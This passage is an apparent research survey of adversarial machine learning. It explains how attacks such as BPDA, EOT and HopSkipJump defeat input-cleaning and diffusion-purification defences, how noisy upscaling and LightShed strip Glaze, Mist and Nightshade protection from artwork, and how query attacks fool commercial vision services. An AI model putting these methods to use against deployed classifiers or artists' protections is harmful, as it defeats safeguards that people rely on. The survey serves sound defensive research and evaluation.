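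They suggest using cleaning to detect attacks instead, by rejecting any picture whose classification changes a lot when the software cleans it. On EfficientNetB0, however, this rule would mostly reject unattacked pictures, because in their own tests cleaning lowered accuracy on those by 8 to 45 percentage points and, by their account, left the answers on attacked pictures largely unchanged.

Compression can help the attacker if it happens before the attack. Most studies assume that the attacker alters an image and the system then compresses it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, also tested the reverse order, using small images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. ResNet-18 classified 79.3% of the clean images correctly, and 23.4% after a single-step attack. JPEG compression after the attack raised accuracy to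 45.9%, but accuracy was only 8.5% when the images were compressed before the attack.

Their explanation is that compression discards detail the classifier was using, which leaves a picture closer to the boundary with another class. For each of 100 correctly classified pictures, they sampled nearby points and found that the share with the right label shrank as JPEG quality fell.

The size of the effect is less certain than those accuracies suggest. The paper's listed default settings give the attack twice the ε when it follows compression, and the paper reports the accuracy under the plain attack as 23.4% in one place and 10.0% in another. In a separate test with equal ε, the difference was much smaller. Accuracy was 38.2% with prior compression and 42.1% without it at ε = 0.02, and 3.8% and 4.5% at ε = 0.08. The attacker also has to alter the image after its last compression, for instance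 by taking a photograph that a social network has already compressed, altering it, and sending it to a system that does not compress it again.

### Attacking through a step without a gradient

The tests by Guo, Xie and their colleagues did not show what would happen if an attacker optimised through the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported such attacks on both defences within months.

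Bit-depth reduction can stop a gradient-based attack without making the image safe. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the attack takes no step and the evaluation counts the image as robust. But an attacker can still change the rounded image. Rounding to 3 bits leaves values about 36 brightness levels apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels (ε = 8) can push about 44% of the pixels across a rounding threshold, and each of those pixels then changes by about 36 levels.

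The paper calls this an obfuscated gradient and describes three forms. The gradient can be missing or wrong, as with rounding. It can be random, as with Xie and colleagues' borders, so that a gradient computed for one draw is unreliable for the next. It can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes back through a very long computation. In all three cases the usual attacks fail, even though the model can still have many adversarial examples.

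For the missing gradient, the paper introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real cleaning step t on the way forward and pretends on the way back that it did nothing:

∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = t(x)

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the original. This works because a cleaning step has to leave the picture looking much the same, so t(x) is close to x. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. If t changes the picture too much for this, the attacker can use another smooth function in place of t to compute the gradient, while keeping t itself in the forward pass. In tests that used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack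 worked far less well or not at all.

To attack random cleaning steps, the paper used Expectation over Transformation, the averaging method behind the printed turtle, but averaged over random draws of the cleaning step instead of camera views. An attacker using this method doesn't have to defeat each of the 12,528 combinations in Xie and colleagues' defence separately. Xie and colleagues had tested their defence with an attack that used the same 21 combinations throughout and overfitted to them.

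An attack on the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0%, using the smallest perturbation they had considered. An attack on Xie and colleagues' defence reduced it from 32.8% to 0.0% with changes limited to about 8 brightness levels, even though an attempt counted as a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Both attacks also made the model give the wrong label the attacker wanted every time.

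The 32.8% figure was a sign that the evaluation might be flawed. It matches the single-step result in the last column of the table above, where the iterative attacks left accuracy at 62.9% and 81.3%. More steps should make a white-box attack stronger, so the paper advises suspecting the evaluation when a single step does better, though the iterative attacks' small perturbations may partly explain the result here. The paper's other warning signs include black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, an attack that still fails on some images with no limit on the perturbation, and random guessing that finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

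These two defences were among nine that the paper examined, all from one 2018 conference and all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two performed as claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The better of the two, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, against attacks with the same limit of about 8 levels.

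### Why random cleaning protects less after retraining

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that averaging over random draws had hardly been necessary. They repeated the attacks on both defences with only one draw at each step. The attacks succeeded 99.0% of the time against Guo and colleagues' defence with 1,000 gradient computations, and 100% of the time against Xie and colleagues' with 200, whereas the earlier attacks had used 30,000 against each. Each step of an iterative attack uses a new random draw, so taking enough small steps has the same effect as averaging. Explicit averaging began to help only when the randomness was much stronger, such as heavy noise over the whole picture.

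One might conclude that the defender should add more randomness. The trouble is that the model then makes more mistakes on clean pictures, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on randomly altered ones until it learns to ignore the alterations. Taken to its end, the model gives the same answer with and without them:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every t and every x

At that point the cleaning step changes no answers, including the wrong answers on adversarial examples.

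Gao and colleagues work this out for a classifier that reads a single number x. One class is centred on +1 and the other on −1, both with a spread of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The attacker may move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1 and a spread of σ. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
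|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, threshold readjusted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Readjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows what Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy. The random shift improves it only because so many answers are wrong before the attack begins. Under attack, the defended classifier gets fewer answers right than the plain one. Readjusting the threshold and taking a vote restore accuracy on clean inputs and remove the apparent gain.

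Real networks behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that chains random transformations together, by applying up to six of them to pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining brought accuracy on clean pictures back above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The researchers accept that random cleaning can still hinder an attacker who does not know the transformations and has few queries.

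### Adding noise and regenerating the picture

Other defences rebuild the input with a generative model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like. Two early examples were among the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Diffusion models revived the approach because they generate much better pictures than earlier models did. They start from random noise and remove it a little at a time, using a network that has learned to tell noise from image.

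DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, starts partway. It first mixes the incoming picture x′ with noise:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings attacked and clean pictures statistically closer together. Too much noise erases the subject, so for CIFAR-10 they stopped a tenth of the way through. On the usual schedule, a is then about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels, while the attack changes each pixel by at most 8.

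With a per-pixel limit of 8, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4, DiffPure kept 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier, and again beat adversarial training. Its biggest advantage was against types of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not seen in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit kept 49.0% accuracy against that type of attack, while DiffPure kept 70.0%. When the limit applied to the perturbation's overall length instead, the network kept 19.2% and DiffPure 70.9%. When the attacker warped the image, the network kept 4.8% and DiffPure 55.0%.

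Nie and colleagues had tried to test the defence properly. Their attacks averaged over 20 random draws and used gradients through the entire process. Computing those gradients is difficult because the denoising network runs many times for each image and the standard method stores every intermediate result in memory. They used the adjoint method, which is exact in theory and needs little memory because it reconstructs those results by running the process in reverse.

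In practice it depends on a numerical solver, and the solver's errors can spoil the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a cruder approach that worked better. Their attack removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the whole computation fits in memory and the standard method applies. The gradient belongs to a slightly different process, but it is a better guide to the real one. The same defence, with the same classifier and the same limit of 8, produced all of these results:

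| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the cleaning as if it did nothing | 81.45% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Fewer, larger steps | 63.60% |
| PGD | Fewer, larger steps | 46.84% |

AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks. The third row shows Nie and colleagues' original result. Lee and Kim recommend plain PGD with averaging for defences of this kind.

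BPDA broke JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, but it is the weakest attack in the table. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's approximation of the defence as doing nothing. That is reasonable for filters and compression, which barely change a picture, but not for diffusion, which makes larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

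The attack used to test a defence can reverse a decision about its design. GDMP, a related defence, can guide the diffusion model to keep its output close to the incoming picture. This guidance improved accuracy on clean pictures and, when tested with BPDA, made almost no difference to accuracy under attack. With Lee and Kim's gradients, accuracy under attack was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the original guidance and 6.88% with a variant that uses a different measure of similarity. Guidance presumably lowers accuracy because an output closer to the attacked picture keeps more of the attack.

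Later work has lowered DiffPure's figures a little further. For a larger classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 71.29%, Lee and Kim reported 51.13%, and an improved attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced the figure to 45.83%. It may fall again, since *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes the randomness of these defences and the computation needed for full gradients as obstacles to evaluating them. Changing the amount of noise does not solve the problem. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that using little noise makes the gradients easier to compute and the attack stronger, while using a lot makes the classifier fail on clean pictures too.

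DiffPure also may not remove perturbations as fully as its name suggests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation. Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise in a nearly deterministic way, accuracy under attack was 39.86% instead of 70.64%, though accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly.

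All these figures come from attacks that could change each pixel only slightly. DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops that limit and makes broad, smooth changes, using a measure of perceived similarity to keep them inconspicuous. Such changes resemble the content of ordinary pictures, so a denoiser tends to leave them in. In tests on CIFAR-10, *TARO* (2026) found that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. This doesn't contradict the 46%, which was measured under the pixel limit, but it weakens the early evidence that DiffPure copes with unfamiliar attacks. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which resisted DiffBreak much better, though the history of these defences is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack it before relying on that result.

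### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim also tested adversarially trained networks and an improved purifier of their own, which cleans each picture eight times with gradually increasing noise. These are the accuracies under attack, with the best adversarially trained network of comparable size in each case:

| Dataset and limit | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier |
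|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 66.01% | 46.84% | 55.82% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 8 levels | 60.90% | 34.30% | 49.65% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 39.11% | 38.71% | 42.15% |

Adversarial training was much more accurate under attack than the purifiers on the two datasets of small images, and about equally accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks on the purifiers ran for only 20 steps instead of 200, so the purifiers' two scores there may be too high. The purifiers reduced accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training did. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 71.5% with DiffPure and 63.9% with the adversarially trained network.

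Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained network made it less robust to Lee and Kim's attack. The network's accuracy under attack was 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with the purifier, and 52.97% when the purifier used more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences helped.

More recent figures suggest that adversarial training is still ahead, although the comparison is indirect. Evans and colleagues list five adversarially trained models that keep 35 to 43% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8. They measured nearly 50% for a sixth model. DiffPure keeps about 46% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes to confuse. Compressing the images before the attack lowered the six models' accuracy under PGD by another 5 to 8 percentage points.

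Adversarial training requires extra computation only while the model is being trained, whereas DiffPure runs a diffusion model on every incoming image. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

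## Protective noise for artists and photographs

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures before publishing them, to stop companies from training face recognition on their photographs or strangers from training an image generator to copy an artist's style. This is poisoning rather than evasion, because any effect on the model comes through its training data. The maker cannot change the perturbation once someone has downloaded the picture, so the attack is fixed, but the model's trainer can still adapt to it.

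### What the tools add to a picture

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced a tool for photographs of faces. It uses a feature extractor Φ, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. For a photograph x, Fawkes takes a photograph x_T of someone whose features are very different and looks for the change δ, called a cloak, that brings the two lists closest together:

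minimise over δ: distance( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) ), keeping the visible change below a limit ρ

A model trained on the cloaked photographs links the person's name to the wrong features. When it later processes an ordinary photograph of that person, for instance from a street camera, the features don't match and it returns someone else's name.

Fawkes worked every time when the trainer used the same feature extractor that had been used to compute the cloaks. With a different extractor, the cloaks moved the features much less, but Shan and colleagues restored protection to 95% or more by computing cloaks on adversarially trained extractors. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to three commercial services and tested each service with 32 uncloaked ones. Standard cloaks prevented recognition in 100% of tests on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. Cloaks from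 an adversarially trained extractor prevented it in every test on all three services, but these tests covered only one person's face.

Glaze, from Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, applies the idea to artistic style. An image generator first repaints the artwork x in a different style T, which gives Ω(x, T). The tool then solves

minimise over δ: distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), keeping the visible change below a limit p

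The two pictures have the same subject and layout, so most of the permitted change affects stylistic features. A forger who fine-tunes (further trains) a generator on the protected pictures should get images in some other style or an incoherent blend.

Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results, counting a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze. With Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the artists rated the protection successful 93 to 94% of the time, compared with 4 to 5% for unprotected pictures. Of 1,156 artists, 92% were willing to post pictures with this much alteration. The success rate stayed above 87% when the forger added noise or JPEG compression before training, and above 85% when the forger also cleaned up the finished imitations. Shan and colleagues warned that a future method might undo the protection.

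### Why the trainer has the advantage

When the makers of a classifier defend it by cleaning its inputs, they commit first and the attacker adapts. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that protective perturbations reverse this order. In each round of the game they describe, users publish new pictures altered with the latest tool, and the trainer adds them to a growing collection and may choose any training method. Once the trainer finds a method that resists an old tool, the trainer can use only the pictures from that tool's period. Because faces change slowly, a model trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise the person at 30, so a better tool can't restore protection that has already failed.

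They tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, with one celebrity at a time using the tool. The recogniser compared each new photograph with the collection and returned the name on the closest match. The tools raised its error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. They then ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and fine-tuned the feature extractor to treat cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person alike. After that, the recogniser made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else. A separate detector found cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

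A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can wait for better models that the protective noise doesn't fool. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the extractor it had been built against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked on several extractors but failed on MagFace and on a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned for faces. MagFace and CLIP both came out shortly before version 1.0, so these failures are evidence of poor transfer to unfamiliar models rather than of protection wearing off. An ImageNet experiment gives better evidence that protection weakens over time. Adversarial images computed against four networks from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

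Updating the tool helped little. Version 1.0 fooled one extractor every time, but that extractor's error rate was only 6% for people who had protected half their pictures with the old version and half with the new one. A single unprotected picture also broke the protection. Fawkes's developers had reported over 80% protection with half the pictures unprotected, but that required a second, decoy identity online. They had also tested classifiers fitted to all of a person's pictures, whereas a recogniser that looks for the closest match needs only one usable picture.

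This undercuts an early hope of Fawkes's developers, who told UChicago News in *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber older ones and the cloaking would start to work.

### Imitating protected art

Glaze's developers had reason to expect better results for style. A weakened cloak may not change a classifier's answer at all, but it should still spoil an imitation because a generator's output varies continuously. Their paper *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) criticises IMPRESS, an early removal method, for, among other things, its reliance on automatic scores and its poor results on contemporary artists.

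In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) took 18 pictures by each of five contemporary and five historical artists and protected them with Glaze 1.1.1 or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". Five online raters compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals, choosing the image of higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style.

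forger's success rate = votes for the image made from protected art ÷ all votes

A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means that it worked almost every time. These are the averages over the two questions and the ten artists:

| What the forger did before or after training | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
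| Added random noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| DiffPure | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| IMPRESS++ (improved IMPRESS) | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Best of the four methods for each image | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a protected picture, then enlarges it with a diffusion model trained on noisy pictures, which removes the noise and most of the perturbation. Glaze's developers had also tried an upscaler, but they trained the generator on JPEG-compressed pictures and then upscaled the imitations it produced. Hönig and colleagues upscaled the protected pictures before training. They also replaced the compression with noise, because the upscaler magnified JPEG artifacts.

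In the last row, the forger gets four attempts against one, and the raters' preferences decide which attempt counts, so the row doesn't mean that protected art makes better training data than unprotected art. The row is still relevant to the risk, because a real forger could also try several methods and keep the best image.

The scores behind the averages varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 12% on quality for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. Some of the low scores came from artists whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected pictures. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part, so the raters were not artists. These raters may still judge much as customers would.

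Glaze also did worse than its developers' results implied when the forger did nothing to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculate that those results correspond to a success rate of at most 10% for the forger, but they measured 26.5%. They think the likely cause is their fine-tuning script, a standard one not designed to defeat Glaze.

### Ordinary image generators as cleaners

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that a forger could remove protective noise with an ordinary image generator and a prompt such as "Denoise the image". In one test they cleaned 19 Van Gogh pictures protected by Mist, then fine-tuned a generator on them to produce imitations. An automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely artists for 74.6% of the imitations, compared with 1.3% without cleaning and 48.2% with a specialised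 removal method. It ranked Van Gogh first only 4.1% of the time, and Hönig and colleagues consider automatic scores of this kind unreliable for style.

They also tried to make protection that would survive cleaning. For 17 face photographs, they ran the cleaner while computing the perturbation, so that each step accounted for the cleaning. Only about 17% of the photographs kept their protection. A larger effort might do better, but its designers would still have to anticipate every generator a forger might use later.

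Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* why a mismatch between models is so damaging to this kind of protection. An adversarial example that fails to transfer to another classifier fails only on that classifier. But when a protected picture passes through a generator that the perturbation doesn't affect, the generator rebuilds the picture without the perturbation, and the clean copy then works in any other model. In 2,100 editing tasks with six protection tools, their cleaner brought the edits much closer to those made from unprotected pictures, even though it had trained only on public pictures and had no access to the tools. Someone using ordinary editing software could remove the protection without intending to. Neither of these 2026 papers tested Glaze or Nightshade.

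### The developers' replies

After Hönig and colleagues' tests, Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They compare Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful without being perfect. The results support this comparison when a forger doesn't try to remove the protection, since all three tools kept the success rate well below 50%. But a picture that has already been downloaded keeps its old protection when Glaze is updated, whereas an updated spam filter checks all later messages.

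Protection adds a little to the computing time a forger needs. In Hönig and colleagues' tests, noisy upscaling took 217 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, or about 65 minutes for an artist's 18 pictures, on top of 40 minutes of fine-tuning. Glaze took about four minutes per picture on different hardware, so the artist spent roughly as much computing time as the forger.

Glaze's developers also argue that noisy upscaling removes the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, especially in faces and in textured or high-contrast work. Hönig and colleagues checked this by cleaning two unprotected originals from each of six artists. Raters preferred the cleaned version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, so they saw almost no loss, although 12 pictures are too few to rule out a loss in particular styles. The developers later acknowledged that their own version of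 the attack gave worse images than Hönig and colleagues' code.

The developers' other answer is to keep updating Glaze. When Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 on one artist's work, it did not stop noisy upscaling. The developers then released version 2.1 with changes aimed at this attack, and offered sample images as evidence. They expect artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again. Doing so can't protect copies that forgers already have, but it may help artists more than it helps people avoiding face recognition, because styles change faster than faces. In the original Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles. Glaze also still had an 87.2% success rate when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, in a test where the forger did not try to clean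 the pictures.

The remaining disagreement is about how artists behave. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The developers reply that most artists understand the limits and need help now. An artist who has to post work online to find customers loses little by using Glaze beyond some time and image quality. False confidence could do real harm to an artist who would otherwise have posted nothing.

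### Nightshade and LightShed

The University of Cambridge (2025) describes Glaze as passive because it makes an artist's style hard for a model to extract. Nightshade is instead meant to damage the model by teaching it to connect the style with unrelated concepts. Hönig and colleagues' success rates measure imitation of one artist at a time, so they don't show how well Nightshade works.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on both Glaze and Nightshade. An attacker runs a public protection tool on many pictures, trains a network on the results to recognise and extract the perturbation, and subtracts it from other protected pictures. The method detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Glaze's developers keep their code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but this method needs only the tool's output.

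Detection weakens Nightshade more than Glaze. A forger who wants one artist's style gains little from knowing that all the artist's pictures have Glaze on them. A company that collects pictures in bulk can discard the ones with Nightshade to avoid the damage. That would at least keep those pictures out of training, which many artists want. If the company can remove the perturbation, as Foerster and colleagues report is possible, it can train on the pictures too.

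It is less clear how well LightShed cleans pictures protected by other tools. In a small study by Pleimling and colleagues, 15 participants compared generated images of cats. In over 85% of pairs, they preferred images made from unprotected pictures to images made from Mist-protected pictures that LightShed had cleaned. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails against Mist. But the participants showed no significant preference between images made from unprotected pictures and images made from uncleaned Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have offered little protection in this test, and LightShed itself may have lowered the quality.

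## Attacking image-recognition services by query

The researchers who broke the cleaning defences and the makers of protective noise all computed their perturbations on models they could run themselves. The model behind a commercial image-recognition service is private, so an attacker without a good copy must work out how to change the pixels from the service's responses to queries.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

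The obvious method is to change one pixel value at a time and watch the score, as the attacker in the four-pixel example did. The Inception v3 classifier takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 268,203 values. At two queries per value, estimating a single gradient would take 536,406 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their attack draws random noise u the size of the picture, adds a little of it for one query and subtracts the same amount for another. If the wanted label scores higher with the noise added than with it subtracted, u points partly in a useful direction. After n such pairs, the estimate is

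∇ₓP(y* | x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ P(y* | x + σuᵢ) − P(y* | x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

Here P(y* | x) is the score of the wrong label y* that the attacker wants, and σ sets how much noise to add. When σ is small, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of the score along uᵢ. Each term is therefore a random direction multiplied by the slope along it, and the average of these terms over many draws is the gradient.

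Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate. Because 25 directions cover almost none of a space with 268,203 dimensions, the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.01). It still points slightly uphill, so the attack takes a small PGD step in that direction, makes a new estimate and repeats. The median attack succeeded after about 230 steps.

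Many services return scores for only the top few labels, so at first the attacker can't see a score for the target label. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and blends in the original picture a little at a time, adjusting the pixels to keep the target label on the list. If the service gives no scores, the attacker can make a substitute by adding random noise to the current picture 50 times and averaging how highly the target label ranks. This average can stand in for a score because noise changes the label more often when a picture is near the edge of the target class than when it is well inside.

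| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These were targeted attacks with random target classes and an ε of about 13 brightness levels, run on a local copy of Inception v3. The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face service limits free users to 20 queries a minute. At that rate, the median attack would take almost ten hours if the attacker could see all the scores and about three months if they could see only labels.

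Ilyas and colleagues also made the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels from an unpublished list of thousands. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They attacked only one photograph, so the demonstration gives no success rate, and they allowed changes of about 26 levels, twice the limit in the local tests. The service also returned "Snow", "Arctic" and "Winter", with scores of 67 to 84%, so the picture would have fooled a program that used only the top label but not one that searched all the returned labels for snow.

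### Following the boundary between two labels

Decision-based attacks need only the final label. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who saw only the label learned nothing from small trial changes. If the picture lies on the boundary between two labels, the attacker can learn from the same changes because some of them switch the label.

Finding the boundary between labels takes few queries. The attacker starts with any picture that the service labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and submits the midpoint between the two. The service's answer determines which half of the line between them the attacker keeps, and the attacker then submits the midpoint of that half. Ten queries locate a change of label to within a thousandth of the line's length.

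The attacker then moves along the boundary towards the original. The Boundary Attack, an early method, did this by random steps, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, blame this blind search for its very large number of queries. HopSkipJump, a later method, first estimates which way the boundary faces. It adds B small random changes uᵢ to the boundary picture z and computes

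direction ≈ (1/B) · Σᵢ φ(z + αuᵢ) · uᵢ

where α is the size of the changes and φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if the right label has come back. This resembles the score-based formula, with a plus or minus one in place of the difference in scores. The attack steps in this direction, deeper into the region of the wrong label, and then searches along the line to the original for the boundary again. Each round should end closer to the original than the last.

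Sign-OPT, another method, works with the distance from the original picture x to the boundary in a direction v:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·v gets a wrong label

It changes v slightly, checks whether g rises or falls, and typically combines 200 such checks before changing direction. RayS simplifies the search by changing every pixel by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer, and then repeats this with smaller blocks.

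These attacks start with a picture that the service already mislabels and use queries to make the perturbation smaller. Researchers therefore report either the perturbation size reached after a given number of queries or the share of pictures whose perturbation fell below a limit.

### Using surrogates to save queries

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, needed far fewer queries because they did most of the work on other models. They took 20 public classifiers as surrogates, gave each a weight wᵢ, and used ordinary gradients to find the picture that did best against the weighted group:

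x*(w) = the picture x′ within ε of x that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x′), y*)

The loss L is small when a surrogate gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker uses the queries only to adjust the 20 weights, rather than hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker raises one weight for a second query, lowers it for a third, keeps whichever picture did better, and moves on to another weight.

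Against VGG-19, a classifier outside the group, the first query produced the target label 54% of the time, before the attack had received any feedback. Fifty queries raised this to 96%. Cai and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision using 100 photographs it had labelled correctly, with an ε of 12 levels. They changed the top label for 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries per image, or about one adjustment of the weights.

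The earlier attack had to produce one particular label, while in the later test any change of the top label counted as a success, so the results don't show that the service became thousands of times easier to attack after 2018. Google's labels for the skiing photograph had included both "skiing" and "ski", and a switch from one to the other would have counted as a success in the later test.

The method also depends on having surrogates that resemble the target. When Cai and colleagues replayed a saved sequence of queries against six other classifiers, nearly all the attacks succeeded on five of them. The sixth was a vision transformer, a design shared by only one of the 20 surrogates. The success rate against it started at 18% and reached 63%. Computing each query took about 18 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method saves queries but uses more computing time.

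### What a resize does to a query attack

Most tests of decision-based attacks had sent pictures straight to a classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues put preprocessing in front of a ResNet-18 on their own machines and gave each attack 5,000 queries per picture. They tuned every attack's settings and measured the average Euclidean length of the perturbation over 1,000 pictures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. These are the results for untargeted HopSkipJump:

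| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Same resize, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Same resize, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only 224 by 224 pixels, so an attack that spreads its changes evenly over all 1,024 by 1,024 produces a perturbation 1,024 ÷ 224 = 4.6 times as long as necessary. This ratio explains the nearest-neighbour result, since 16.5 is 4.6 times 3.6. The paper's headline claim, that a preprocessor makes query attacks up to seven times less effective, is based on a figure of 28.5. That figure matches HopSkipJump's result with its default settings, which tuning reduced to 16.5.

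Part of the gap also comes from the choice of measure. A change of length 16.5 spread over the whole large picture typically shifts each colour value by about 2.4 brightness levels, and a change of length 3.7 concentrated on the pixels that survive shifts each value it alters by about the same amount. Under a per-pixel cap, as used in most other experiments, the two attacks would look about equally strong, although the first alters the whole picture and the second only 5% of it.

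With JPEG compression, the attack that accounted for it needed less than half the perturbation it needed with no preprocessing. This is probably because rounding can enlarge a small change, which is also why bit-depth reduction was a poor defence.

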